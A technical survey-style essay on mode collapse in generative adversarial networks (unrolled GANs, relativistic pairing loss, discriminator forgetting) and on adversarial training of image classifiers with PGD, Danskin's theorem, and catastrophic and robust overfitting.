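A mode of a data distribution is a region where examples cluster, such as the images of one digit in a set of handwritten digits. "Mode collapse" covers several failures to reproduce these clusters. In full collapse, the generator turns every noise vector into nearly the same output. In partial collapse, the outputs differ but have too much in common. Goodfellow's examples are images that repeat the same colours and textures, or that show one dog from several angles. He describes full collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In mode dropping, the generator may produce varied samples from some clusters and none from others. The terms are used loosely. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), for example, uses "mode collapse" and "mode dropping" interchangeably and distinguishes them only in a footnote.

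Goodfellow and colleagues called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014, when they introduced GANs and warned against letting the discriminator fall behind the generator.

### The max-min account

When the discriminator is fixed, the generator does best by putting every sample at the point the discriminator rates highest, just as the best reply in the coin example was to produce only tails.

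Each gradient step for the generator treats the discriminator as fixed, so the generator moves partway towards the single point the discriminator rates highest. The discriminator then learns to reject samples there and rates another point highest, and the generator moves towards that one. Goodfellow explains mode collapse this way. Training is meant to solve min over G of max over D, where the generator must do well against a discriminator that responds to it. Simultaneous gradient steps do not favour that order over the reverse, and they often behave like max over D of min over G, where the generator responds to a fixed discriminator.

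Min-max and max-min have the same value if the players choose p_g and D directly. If the discriminator's highest output is M, then V is at most log M + log(1 − M) after the generator's best response. This bound is largest at M = 1/2, where it equals −log 4, the min-max value. But the discriminator that achieves it outputs 1/2 everywhere, so all generators score the same against it, including a fully collapsed one. Only the min-max order therefore singles out the data distribution. This account of mode collapse is about how the players move, and it is related to the circling in the game xy.

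### Unrolling the discriminator

If the trouble is that the generator ignores the discriminator's response, putting the response into its gradient should help. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested this. Before each generator update, they simulate K gradient steps of the discriminator with step size η, starting from its current weights w:

$$w_0 = w, \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\, \nabla_w V(\theta, w_k), \qquad f_K(\theta, w) = V(\theta, w_K).$$

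The generator descends f_K instead of V. The discriminator afterwards takes one ordinary step from w, not from w_K. With K = 0 this is standard training, and as K grows f_K approaches the value against a fully trained discriminator. Since w_K depends on θ, the generator's gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}(\theta, w_K) + \left(\frac{\partial w_K}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial V}{\partial w}(\theta, w_K).$$

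The first term is the ordinary gradient against a discriminator that has taken K more steps. The second measures how a change in the generator would alter those K steps. If the generator starts to concentrate on one point, the simulated discriminator lowers its rating of that point, and the second term discourages the generator from concentrating there.

The game f(x, y) = xy shows why unrolling can stop the cycling. After K simulated steps, y becomes y + Kηx, so f_K = xy + Kηx², and its slope in x is y + 2Kηx. The Kηx² term adds curvature in x that the original game lacks, so with infinitesimal steps (x, y) spirals in to (0, 0). Half of the damping comes from evaluating the gradient at the updated y, and half from differentiating through the updates.

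Metz and colleagues first tried the method on eight narrow Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. With standard training, the generator put substantial probability on only one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without settling. With ten unrolling steps, it quickly spread out and converged to all eight clusters. A harder test used a recurrent generator that drew handwritten digits one column at a time against a convolutional discriminator. Standard training cycled through digit-like blobs, while training with 20 unrolling steps produced samples that appeared to cover the data.

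An appendix complicates the explanation based on foresight. On the ring, three unrolling steps were at first enough with or without the second gradient term. Metz and colleagues suspected that on such an easy problem the discriminator was nearly optimal at each generator step, in which case ∂V/∂w is close to zero and the second term vanishes. When they slowed the discriminator to one update for every five of the generator, training needed five unrolling steps with both terms and ten without the second. The xy game gives the same factor of two, though that may be a coincidence. The benefit on the original ring therefore came from a discriminator that had caught up with the generator. This fits the 2014 warning, but it fits less well with Goodfellow's remark that extra discriminator updates do not usually bring a clear improvement in practice.

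### A thousand stacked digits

To count modes on images, Metz and colleagues stacked three random MNIST digits as the red, green and blue channels of one picture, which gives 1,000 equally likely combinations. A separate classifier identified the digits in 25,600 generated pictures, and a combination counted as covered if it appeared at least once. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times, so it would almost certainly cover all of them.

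| Discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Half size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten unrolling steps improved coverage with both discriminators, but the discriminator's size had the larger effect in the table. Doubling it without unrolling raised coverage from 31 modes to 628. With the half-size discriminator, coverage fell between no unrolling and one step, but the drop is within the noise, since the standard error of the 628 is about 141.

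Counting a mode as covered after a single sample is also generous. Metz and colleagues also report the KL divergence of the generated combinations from the uniform distribution, which unrolling reduced from 5.99 to 4.66 with the quarter-size discriminator. If these values use natural logarithms, the output was as uneven as an equal split over about 2.5 combinations without unrolling and about 9.5 with it. For the half-size discriminator, the corresponding figures are about 76 and 239. Unrolling helped on both measures, but the generator credited with 327 modes drew most of its samples from far fewer.

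The paper also reports that, contrary to an earlier report, reasonably sized models covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling, so the test used smaller networks. It therefore shows how unrolling affects networks chosen because they collapse, but not how often ordinary networks collapse.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" also tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where the samples looked equally good with and without unrolling. Diversity was measured by searching for the noise vector whose output came closest to a given training image. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 with standard training to 0.0181 with ten unrolling steps. Of the four settings compared, ten steps gave the best match for 61% of the images and standard training for fewer than 1%. A GAN can therefore lose variety without its samples looking any worse. Results were less regular on digits painted in random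 colours. One step made the match to the true colours worse at every network size, perhaps because it introduced oscillation, while five steps improved it. The computation needed for each training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

### The choice of divergence

An older explanation attributes mode collapse to the quantity that the generator minimises. The divergence KL(p_data‖p_g) becomes infinite if the generator misses any part of the data, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. Suppose the data form eight equal clusters. A generator that covers seven of them perfectly has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.045, out of a maximum of 0.693, and a softened reverse KL (the divergence that the non-saturating loss approximately minimises) of 0.021. The pressure to cover the last cluster is indeed weak. But a generator confined to one cluster has a Jensen-Shannon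 divergence of 0.497, so this divergence heavily penalises the collapse seen on the ring.

Goodfellow gives two further reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence causes mode collapse. First, GANs trained to minimise an approximation of KL(p_data‖p_g) still produce only a few modes. Second, the reverse divergence, KL(p_g‖p_data), favours covering as many modes as the model has capacity for, but GANs often produce fewer. Goodfellow concludes that the cause is a defect in the training procedure. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because these GANs minimise the divergence only if the discriminator is optimal, but it does show that changing the divergence is not enough to prevent mode collapse.

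### Discriminators too small to notice

In 2017 Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size may not detect missing modes, although every argument so far has relied on a good enough discriminator doing so. For a discriminator of size n, there can be a generator that produces only about n log n/ε² different images and still scores within ε of the optimum. As in opinion polling, a large enough random sample of real images gives nearly the same average as the full distribution for every discriminator of that size, so a generator that produces only the images in the sample scores almost as well as one that produces the full distribution. These images need not come from the training set.

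Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested trained GANs for mode collapse using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and had a person check those pairs for duplicates. If batches of s images contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can effectively produce around s² distinct images.

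When a standard convolutional GAN was trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a sample of 400 generated images had about a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests that the GAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. With 640 images, the chance rose to 90%. If all faces are equally likely, the birthday formula gives about 115,000 faces from the first result and 89,000 from the second, so the two agree fairly well. A model that also trains an encoder from images back to noise needed 1,000 images rather than 400, implying about a million faces. On CIFAR-10, a GAN trained with class labels produced duplicates within 50 images of cars or frogs and within 500 of aeroplanes or ships. The duplicates differed from the nearest training images, which is evidence against memorisation.

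As Arora and Zhang acknowledge, a repeated image shows only that a GAN produces some images too often. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time and otherwise varied endlessly would fail the test, though repeating a face that often is also a fault. Their other experiment is more relevant to the theorem. They trained GANs with eight sizes of discriminator, and variety grew almost in proportion to size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test. The result matches the jump from 31 to 628 modes on the stacked digits, but neither experiment isolates the effect of what a discriminator can detect. A larger discriminator may also learn faster and stay closer to its optimum, which would reduce mode collapse under the max-min account too.

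In 2016, Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination, which gives the discriminator measures of how close each sample is to the others in its batch. A standard discriminator rates samples one at a time, so a convincing picture of a dog gets the same rating even if the rest of the batch shows the same dog. With minibatch discrimination, the discriminator can use repetition as evidence that samples are fake. The generator's payoff is then no longer linear in its distribution, and putting all the probability on one point is no longer its best response. Goodfellow reports that the method reduced collapse enough for other defects, such as wrong numbers of body parts and faulty perspective, to become the most obvious ones. This evidence comes from how the samples looked rather than from a count of modes, and Goodfellow warns that small changes to the features made performance much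 worse.

### Bad basins and the relativistic pairing loss

Collapse can persist even if the discriminator has unlimited capacity and is always optimal. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) shows this for a finite set of samples. Suppose there are two data points, a and b, and the generator outputs two points, both at a. One real and two generated points share position a, so the best discriminator outputs 1/3 there and 1 at b, and V is −0.955. If one generated point moves slightly away from a, the best discriminator outputs 0 at its new position and 1/2 at a, and V increases to −0.693. The generator is trained to minimize V, so it moves the point back. V would have to rise before the generator could gradually reach the global minimum of −1.386, which has one generated point on each data point.

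This is consistent with the cost being convex in p_g. If probability could pass directly from a to b, V would decrease throughout. But a generator's samples have to move through the space between, where there are no data, and the discriminator identifies them there as generated. With n data points and n outputs, every arrangement that places all outputs on data points, with at least two of them on the same point, is a strict local minimum. There are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, or nearly ten billion for n = 10.

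The remedy is to judge each generated point g_i against one real point r_i, instead of against a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic pairing loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed earlier, gives the discriminator a score function s and the objective

$$\max_s\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(s(r_i) - s(g_i)\big).$$

When both outputs are at a, the pair (a, a) contributes log ½ whatever s is, and the pair (b, a) contributes nothing once s(b) is high enough, so the average is −0.347. The output paired with b can then move away from a without changing the loss, because its pair still contributes nothing. When it reaches b, the loss drops to −0.693. Sun and colleagues prove that from any arrangement there is a path to the global minimum along which the loss never rises, but they caution that a training algorithm may not find it. In the two-point example, most of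 the path is flat, so even a perfect discriminator would not indicate which way to move the output.

The pairing loss removes the basins but keeps the incentive to collapse described in the max-min account. With the score function s fixed and the pairs drawn at random, the generator still does best by putting every sample where s is highest. The loss therefore makes it possible, at least in principle, to tell the two explanations apart.

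Sun and colleagues trained non-saturating versions of both losses on two clusters at 0 and 4. With the original loss, the samples gathered near 0 and the discriminator's loss fell to about 0.48, which is half of 0.955 because they average over real and generated points together. At iteration 2,800 the discriminator output about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as the theory predicts for a collapsed state. This match is unusually specific evidence that the generator was stuck in a basin. The generator eventually escaped with both losses, after about 800 iterations with the pairing loss and roughly three times as many with the original, and wider networks escaped faster. When the clusters were of unequal size, training with the original loss ended in collapse, while the pairing loss reproduced the right proportions.

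On images, the advantage of the pairing loss depended on the rest of the set-up. Sun and colleagues measured it by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. On CIFAR-10 with a plain convolutional network, pairing lowered FID from 49.1 to 33.8. The gap shrank to about one point with spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the discriminator can change, but widened again to 14 points when a residual network had only a quarter of its channels. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, pairing made the plain network slightly worse, raising FID from 50.4 to 52.5. Since FID mixes image quality with variety, these results support the landscape theory only indirectly. Averaging the generator's weights over training, a remedy for oscillation, lowered FID with both losses and left the gap about the same, which suggests that oscillation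 and bad basins are separate problems.

### Forgetting by the discriminator

A generator on the ring eventually returns to a cluster that the discriminator had learned to reject. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) and *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network tends to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. The discriminator trains against only the generator's current samples, so its updates overwrite what it learned from earlier ones.

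Thanh-Tung and Tran observed the discriminator's forgetting directly. On the ring, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. Its gradients pointed away from the current fakes in nearly the same direction for all of them, so the samples moved as a group instead of spreading out. On MNIST, they plotted the discriminator's output along a random line through each real image. A good discriminator's output should peak at the real image, but theirs sloped steadily down along the line at iteration 100,000 and steadily up at iteration 200,000 in all ten runs. A convolutional network trained on faces forgot less, but forgetting reappeared on CIFAR-10. With a gradient penalty, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output as its input changes, real images became peaks and the samples were more varied.

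To preserve the discriminator's memory, Liang and colleagues add a penalty of the form

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(w_i - \bar w_i)^2,$$

where w̄ is a weighted average of past weights and S_i estimates how much weight i mattered for recognising earlier fakes. They report better images on faces and CIFAR-10 and better generated captions. But this penalty also gives the discriminator curvature in its own weights, and such curvature damps rotation whether or not anything is remembered. Gradient penalties have the same ambiguity.

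Metz and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of memory. They trained the generator on the ring against an ensemble of the discriminator's recent versions and saw no gain in stability. Spacing the versions further apart made training worse, which they attributed to the generator exploiting regions where the old discriminators had never been accurate. These results count against forgetting as an independent cause. A discriminator that tracks the generator's current position has to discard its earlier ratings, so forgetting may largely be the discriminator's side of the same chase.

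### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Mode collapse remains the central concern with adversarial training, according to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026). Much recent work is about detecting it. *CADMA* (2026) takes a mixture of seven Gaussian clusters and gradually moves the generated samples from six of them into the seventh, so that true coverage falls from 1 to 1/7. Several standard recall scores, which are supposed to detect when generated samples miss part of the data, stayed high even when most of the samples had moved.

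*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes missing clusters from a lack of variety within clusters. It compares recall, the share of real examples that lie close to the region spanned by generated samples, with coverage, the share of real examples that have a generated sample among their near neighbours. On data spread evenly round a ring, a GAN with a gradient penalty reached a recall of 0.948 but a coverage of only 0.372, because its samples bunched on short arcs. Adding a second network trained to identify the noise vector that produced each sample raised coverage to 0.841 and left recall almost unchanged. This method pairs noise with outputs and is unrelated to the relativistic pairing loss. In the paper's plots, samples still bunched under the relativistic loss, as one would expect if that loss removes basins but not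 the incentive to concentrate samples.

On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, matching noise to outputs raised coverage from 0.637 to 0.731. With augmentation, which shows the discriminator randomly altered images, the two methods scored 0.780 and 0.784. Lin and colleagues interpret this as augmentation masking the remaining collapse. A simpler explanation is that augmentation had already fixed most of the collapse this measure detects. Lin and colleagues also argue that the standard objective does not penalise mapping many noise vectors to the same output. It does not penalise this directly, but a sufficiently capable discriminator can detect it if it distorts the output distribution.

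Theoretical work has become more exact, but it studies simpler networks. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) studies a linear generator that has to learn a few directions hidden in high-dimensional noise, with a discriminator that scores samples by a quadratic function. The paper derives equations for the whole course of training in the limit of many dimensions. If the generator assumes too little variation along the hidden directions, full recovery can become unstable, and training can settle at an equilibrium where the generator has recovered them only partly. The discriminator also cannot distinguish between mixtures of clusters with the same second moments (averages of squares and products), so any two such mixtures lead to identical training. Bond and Doğan present these mechanisms only as hypotheses about deep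 networks.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes how mode collapse spreads, but not what starts it. In its formula, the output for a new noise vector is biased toward the same modes as the outputs already trained, so more outputs concentrate on a few modes. Collapse can also occur without an adversary. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) finds that models that move samples along a learned flow can merge two modes into one when the rank of their weight matrices is too low.

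### Optimisation failure or faulty objective

Collapse onto one or a few clusters looks mainly like an optimisation failure. On the ring, the same networks with the same V covered all eight clusters once the generator trained against a more up-to-date discriminator, so neither the generator's capacity nor the objective prevented full coverage. Results from population methods suggest something similar. In *Multi-population GAN Training* (2025), an evolutionary scheme that replaces each generation of networks with its offspring covered all eight clusters in the median run of every configuration, while schemes that let older networks survive often missed some.

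Bad basins come partly from the objective and partly from the optimization method. The data distribution still minimizes V, but the objective's shape makes that solution hard to reach by moving samples. Another loss with the same solution can do better.

The loss of finer variety is the stronger argument against the objective. If a discriminator of a given size cannot distinguish 100,000 faces from all possible faces, better optimisation will not push the generator to produce more. The theorem shows that this can happen, and the duplicate counts are consistent with it. To show that it does happen, an experiment would have to vary the discriminator's size while training each discriminator close to its optimum before every generator step. Arora and Zhang varied only the size. Metz and colleagues varied both size and unrolling, but only on networks they had shrunk until the networks collapsed.

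## Experiments on adversarial training of classifiers

In adversarial training of classifiers, the maximising player gets close to its best reply before each step of the minimising player, which is rarely attempted in GAN training. The method is a response to the fact that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *RobustBench*, a public collection of classifiers tested under attack by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Its accuracy drops to 0.00% if an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

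### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training the classifier on the worst change an attacker could make. Let L(θ, u, c) be the loss of a classifier with weights θ on an image u whose correct label is c. This is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to c. The objective is

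$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, u+\delta, c)\Big].$$

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the upper limit on ‖δ‖∞. The weights θ correspond to x, and the changes to all the training images together correspond to y. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle point problem, but only the min-max order matters here, because an attacker acts after training has finished. For a neural network, the loss is nonconvex in θ and nonconcave in δ.

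The attack climbs the loss by changing the image while the weights stay fixed. It starts from a random δ within the budget and repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_u L(\theta, u+\delta, c)\big).$$

Each step moves every value in the image by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value that exceeds the perturbation budget back to the budget's limit. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it is an ascent method, as Cevher (2023) notes in *Lecture 11*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the unperturbed image.

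Suppose an "image" has two values, u = (0.5, 0.2), and the correct label +1, and a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1). Its score w·u is 0.8, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.371. Let ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, and start from δ = (0, 0) for simplicity. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is (−0.62, 0.31), so the first step gives δ = (−0.2, 0.2), which lowers the score to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.598. The second step gives (−0.4, 0.4), which is clipped to (−0.3, 0.3). The score is now −0.1, so the classifier mislabels the image, and the loss is 0.744.

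Training then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step, using the perturbed image (0.2, 0.5) instead of the original. The gradient with respect to w is (−0.105, −0.262), so with a learning rate of 1 the weights become (2.105, −0.738). The worst change is still (−0.3, 0.3), but the resulting loss has fallen to 0.667 and the classifier now labels the perturbed image correctly.

### Danskin's theorem

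The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues used a theorem that Danskin proved in the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in a compact set S. Suppose that g is continuous and differentiable in θ, with a gradient ∇θ g that is continuous in both variables. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

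$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*),$$

where S\*(θ) is the set of all maximisers. If there is only one maximiser δ\*, then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇θ g(θ, δ\*), the gradient with the perturbation held constant.

A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation, but near a maximum this shift changes the loss only to second order. The second gradient term in unrolled GANs vanishes for the same reason when the discriminator is optimal. In the two-value example, δ\* is at a corner of the permitted square and does not move.

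Mądry and colleagues mention two ways in which neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Common units such as the ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, have a kink where the derivative jumps, and PGD may stop at a local maximum. They argue that training will never hit a kink exactly. For local maxima, they apply the theorem to a smaller set on which the local maximum is the global one, so the update makes progress only against an attacker confined to that set.

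A poor local maximum can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the inner problem is to maximise max(δ, 0)² over [−1, 1]. The maximum is at δ = 1, but the function is flat for negative δ, and if the inner maximisation returns a negative δ, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is only approximate, and justifies the method with experiments in which training seems to work.

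### What Mądry and colleagues found in 2017

To test how hard the inner problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the allowed perturbation range, so the runs had not all found the same one. Yet the losses at these maxima were tightly clustered, with no outliers. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

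They then trained networks with 40 attack steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Each time an image came up, the attack started from one new random point.

| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |

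An ordinarily trained network of the same design as the CIFAR-10 network had 3.5% accuracy against the strongest attack. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues concluded from these results that the problem was tractable in practice, though nonconvex and nonconcave. Their conclusion concerns particular networks and images, so it is compatible with proofs that the general problem is hard.

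The restarts show only where gradient ascent ends up, and Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. The starting point also affected the results somewhat. On MNIST, going from one restart to 20 with the same 40 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the images a single run had missed an adversarial example that another run found.

MNIST may also be unusually easy. The robust network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and those three cut off pixel values below a threshold. This removes most small perturbations from an image that is nearly all black or white, but it would destroy much of a photograph. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD learned to give every image the same label.

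### Stronger attacks and later scores

Adversarial training with PGD lost only a few points of accuracy when better attacks were designed, while many other defences from the same period failed completely. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 46.06% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and Croce and colleagues list the same model at 43.21% under AutoAttack. The tractability claim holds up fairly well here, since gradient ascent had already found most of the adversarial examples that stronger attacks find.

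The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in the RobustBench model collection is 73.71%, from a 2024 network that scores 93.68% on unperturbed images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced that network, attributes gains in robust accuracy to more computation, better synthetic training images and a better balance between network size and data. It also predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy. People failed to classify many of the perturbed images that the network got wrong, which suggests that some changes within the perturbation budget alter what the image shows, and that part of the remaining 26% error comes from the test rather than the optimisation.

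### Catastrophic overfitting

The inner problem is much harder to solve with a one-step attack. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM steps of 8/255 from the unperturbed image. Its accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% against PGD. Starting from a random perturbation raised accuracy against PGD to 44.01%, and increasing the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, after about 12 minutes of training. With a step of 16/255, it was 0.00% again.

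Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can happen suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which accuracy against PGD collapsed around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped.

A one-step attack such as FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction in which it first rises. Suppose the loss along some direction is 1 + sin(πδ/ε). It rises at δ = 0, so FGSM goes straight to δ = ε, where the loss is back to 1. The maximum of 2 is halfway, at δ = ε/2, and an attack with steps of ε/4 would find it. Training can lower the loss on FGSM examples by bending the function in this way, without making the classifier more robust.

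*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) identifies this local bending as the main cause and finds it even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. It reports that random starts, the remedy proposed by Wong and colleagues, did not reliably prevent the collapse and helped mainly by making the perturbations smaller. It instead proposes penalising differences between the gradients at different points within the perturbation budget.

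The difficulty of the inner problem depends on the network's weights, which training selects. The 2017 finding by Mądry and colleagues came from networks trained ordinarily or with a multi-step attack, so it may not extend to networks trained with a weaker attack. Such training can lead to weights for which the weaker attack fails to solve the inner problem.

### Robust overfitting

Even with a good attack, more training can make a classifier less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust error, the share of test images misclassified under attack. This error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at the 100th pass through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on perturbed training images kept falling. On the much larger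 ImageNet dataset, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Stopping training at its best point matched several years of proposed improvements. TRADES, a leading method that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, no better than plain PGD training with early stopping. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test set, which makes their figure slightly optimistic, but TRADES had also used an early checkpoint. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the overfitting, and no regularisation method they tried, when used alone, clearly beat early stopping.

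In robust overfitting, the optimiser lowers the worst-case loss on the training images, but the classifier generalises poorly to other images. Robust overfitting is therefore consistent with the claim that the min-max problem is tractable, though it shows that solving the problem more completely on a finite dataset can give a worse classifier.

### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues inferred from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser δ\* lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false when there is more than one maximiser.

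Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, gives a counterexample to the corollary. The maximum of xδ over δ in [−1, 1] is |x|, and at x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the direction −1 raises |x|. The corollary's proof relies on the inference that φ falls in the direction opposite the gradient because it rises along the gradient, but at a kink φ can rise in both directions.

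No direction leads down from x = 0, so an example with two weights is more useful. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) with respect to the weights. A small step along (−2, −1), against the first gradient, lowers the loss from the first perturbation but raises the loss from the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A small step along (0, −1) lowers both. Latorre and colleagues' method finds such directions by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. Here, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is (0, 1), and the method steps in the opposite direction.

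Exact ties between inner maxima are rare, and away from them a small enough step reduces the worst-case loss. But near a tie, a step of ordinary size can fail to reduce it, and the 2017 experiments had found many maxima that were far apart but had similar losses. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows the same pattern in newer measurements. These similar losses made the inner problem look easy, but they also weaken the justification for the outer step.

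The flaw seems to matter little in practice. Latorre and colleagues report that their method gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. But standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and they say current theory cannot explain why. One possible reason is that new random starts produce different perturbations on each pass, so successive updates average over the maximisers that a single update ignores.

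### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticize the objective itself. Classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, is what ultimately matters. Gradient methods cannot use it because it is flat almost everywhere, so both players use the cross-entropy, an upper bound on it. Minimizing this bound is a sound strategy for the defender, but maximizing it does not guarantee the attacker a higher classification error.

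Cevher illustrates this with four classes. Under one perturbation, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Under another, it gives the correct class 0.26 and the others 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first causes a mistake, but the second has a higher cross-entropy (1.347 against 0.713), so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second.

In Robey and colleagues' formulation, the attacker instead maximises the margin by which some wrong class outscores the correct one. A positive margin means the image is misclassified, so maximising the margin over all wrong classes finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, if the maximisation is exact. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the two players' losses no longer sum to zero, as with the non-saturating GAN loss. The attack must run once for each wrong class, which is nine times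 per image on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, this training almost eliminated robust overfitting. Accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45.67% at the best checkpoint to 45.39% at the last, while with standard PGD training it fell from 46.74% to 39.90%. The two methods were about equally robust at their best checkpoints. The cross-entropy attack missed some adversarial examples, since the PGD-trained network was 45.91% accurate against 40 steps of PGD but 43.64% accurate against ten steps of the margin attack.

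Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from training on the wrong objective, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this view. The experiments support their proposed remedy better than this explanation. Rice and colleagues found that the worst-case cross-entropy on test images also rises during overfitting. If the only problem were a mismatch between cross-entropy and error, the cross-entropy should have kept falling.

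### Why a discriminator is harder to handle

In adversarial training, the attacker has a separate maximization problem for each image. On CIFAR-10, each problem has 3,072 variables, each limited to ±8/255, and seven gradient steps get close to the highest loss that gradient ascent can find. The attacker then discards the perturbation and starts over. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, is a whole network whose weights affect its output on every image, and training keeps those weights from step to step, updating them only slightly before each generator step. Cevher remarks that one cannot use Danskin's theorem to solve GANs as one does for adversarial training.

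The game f(x, y) = xy shows how much this matters. If y is confined to [−1, 1] and jumps to its best response before every step of x, then y is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so x descends |x|. With steps of 0.1 from x = 0.95, x reaches 0.05 after nine steps and then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. Smaller steps make this oscillation smaller. If y instead takes gradient steps from its last position, as a discriminator does, the pair (x, y) circles or spirals outwards.

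Adversarial training may never converge if the attacker replies exactly and the classifier also jumps to its own best reply instead of taking small steps. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique and robust equilibrium.

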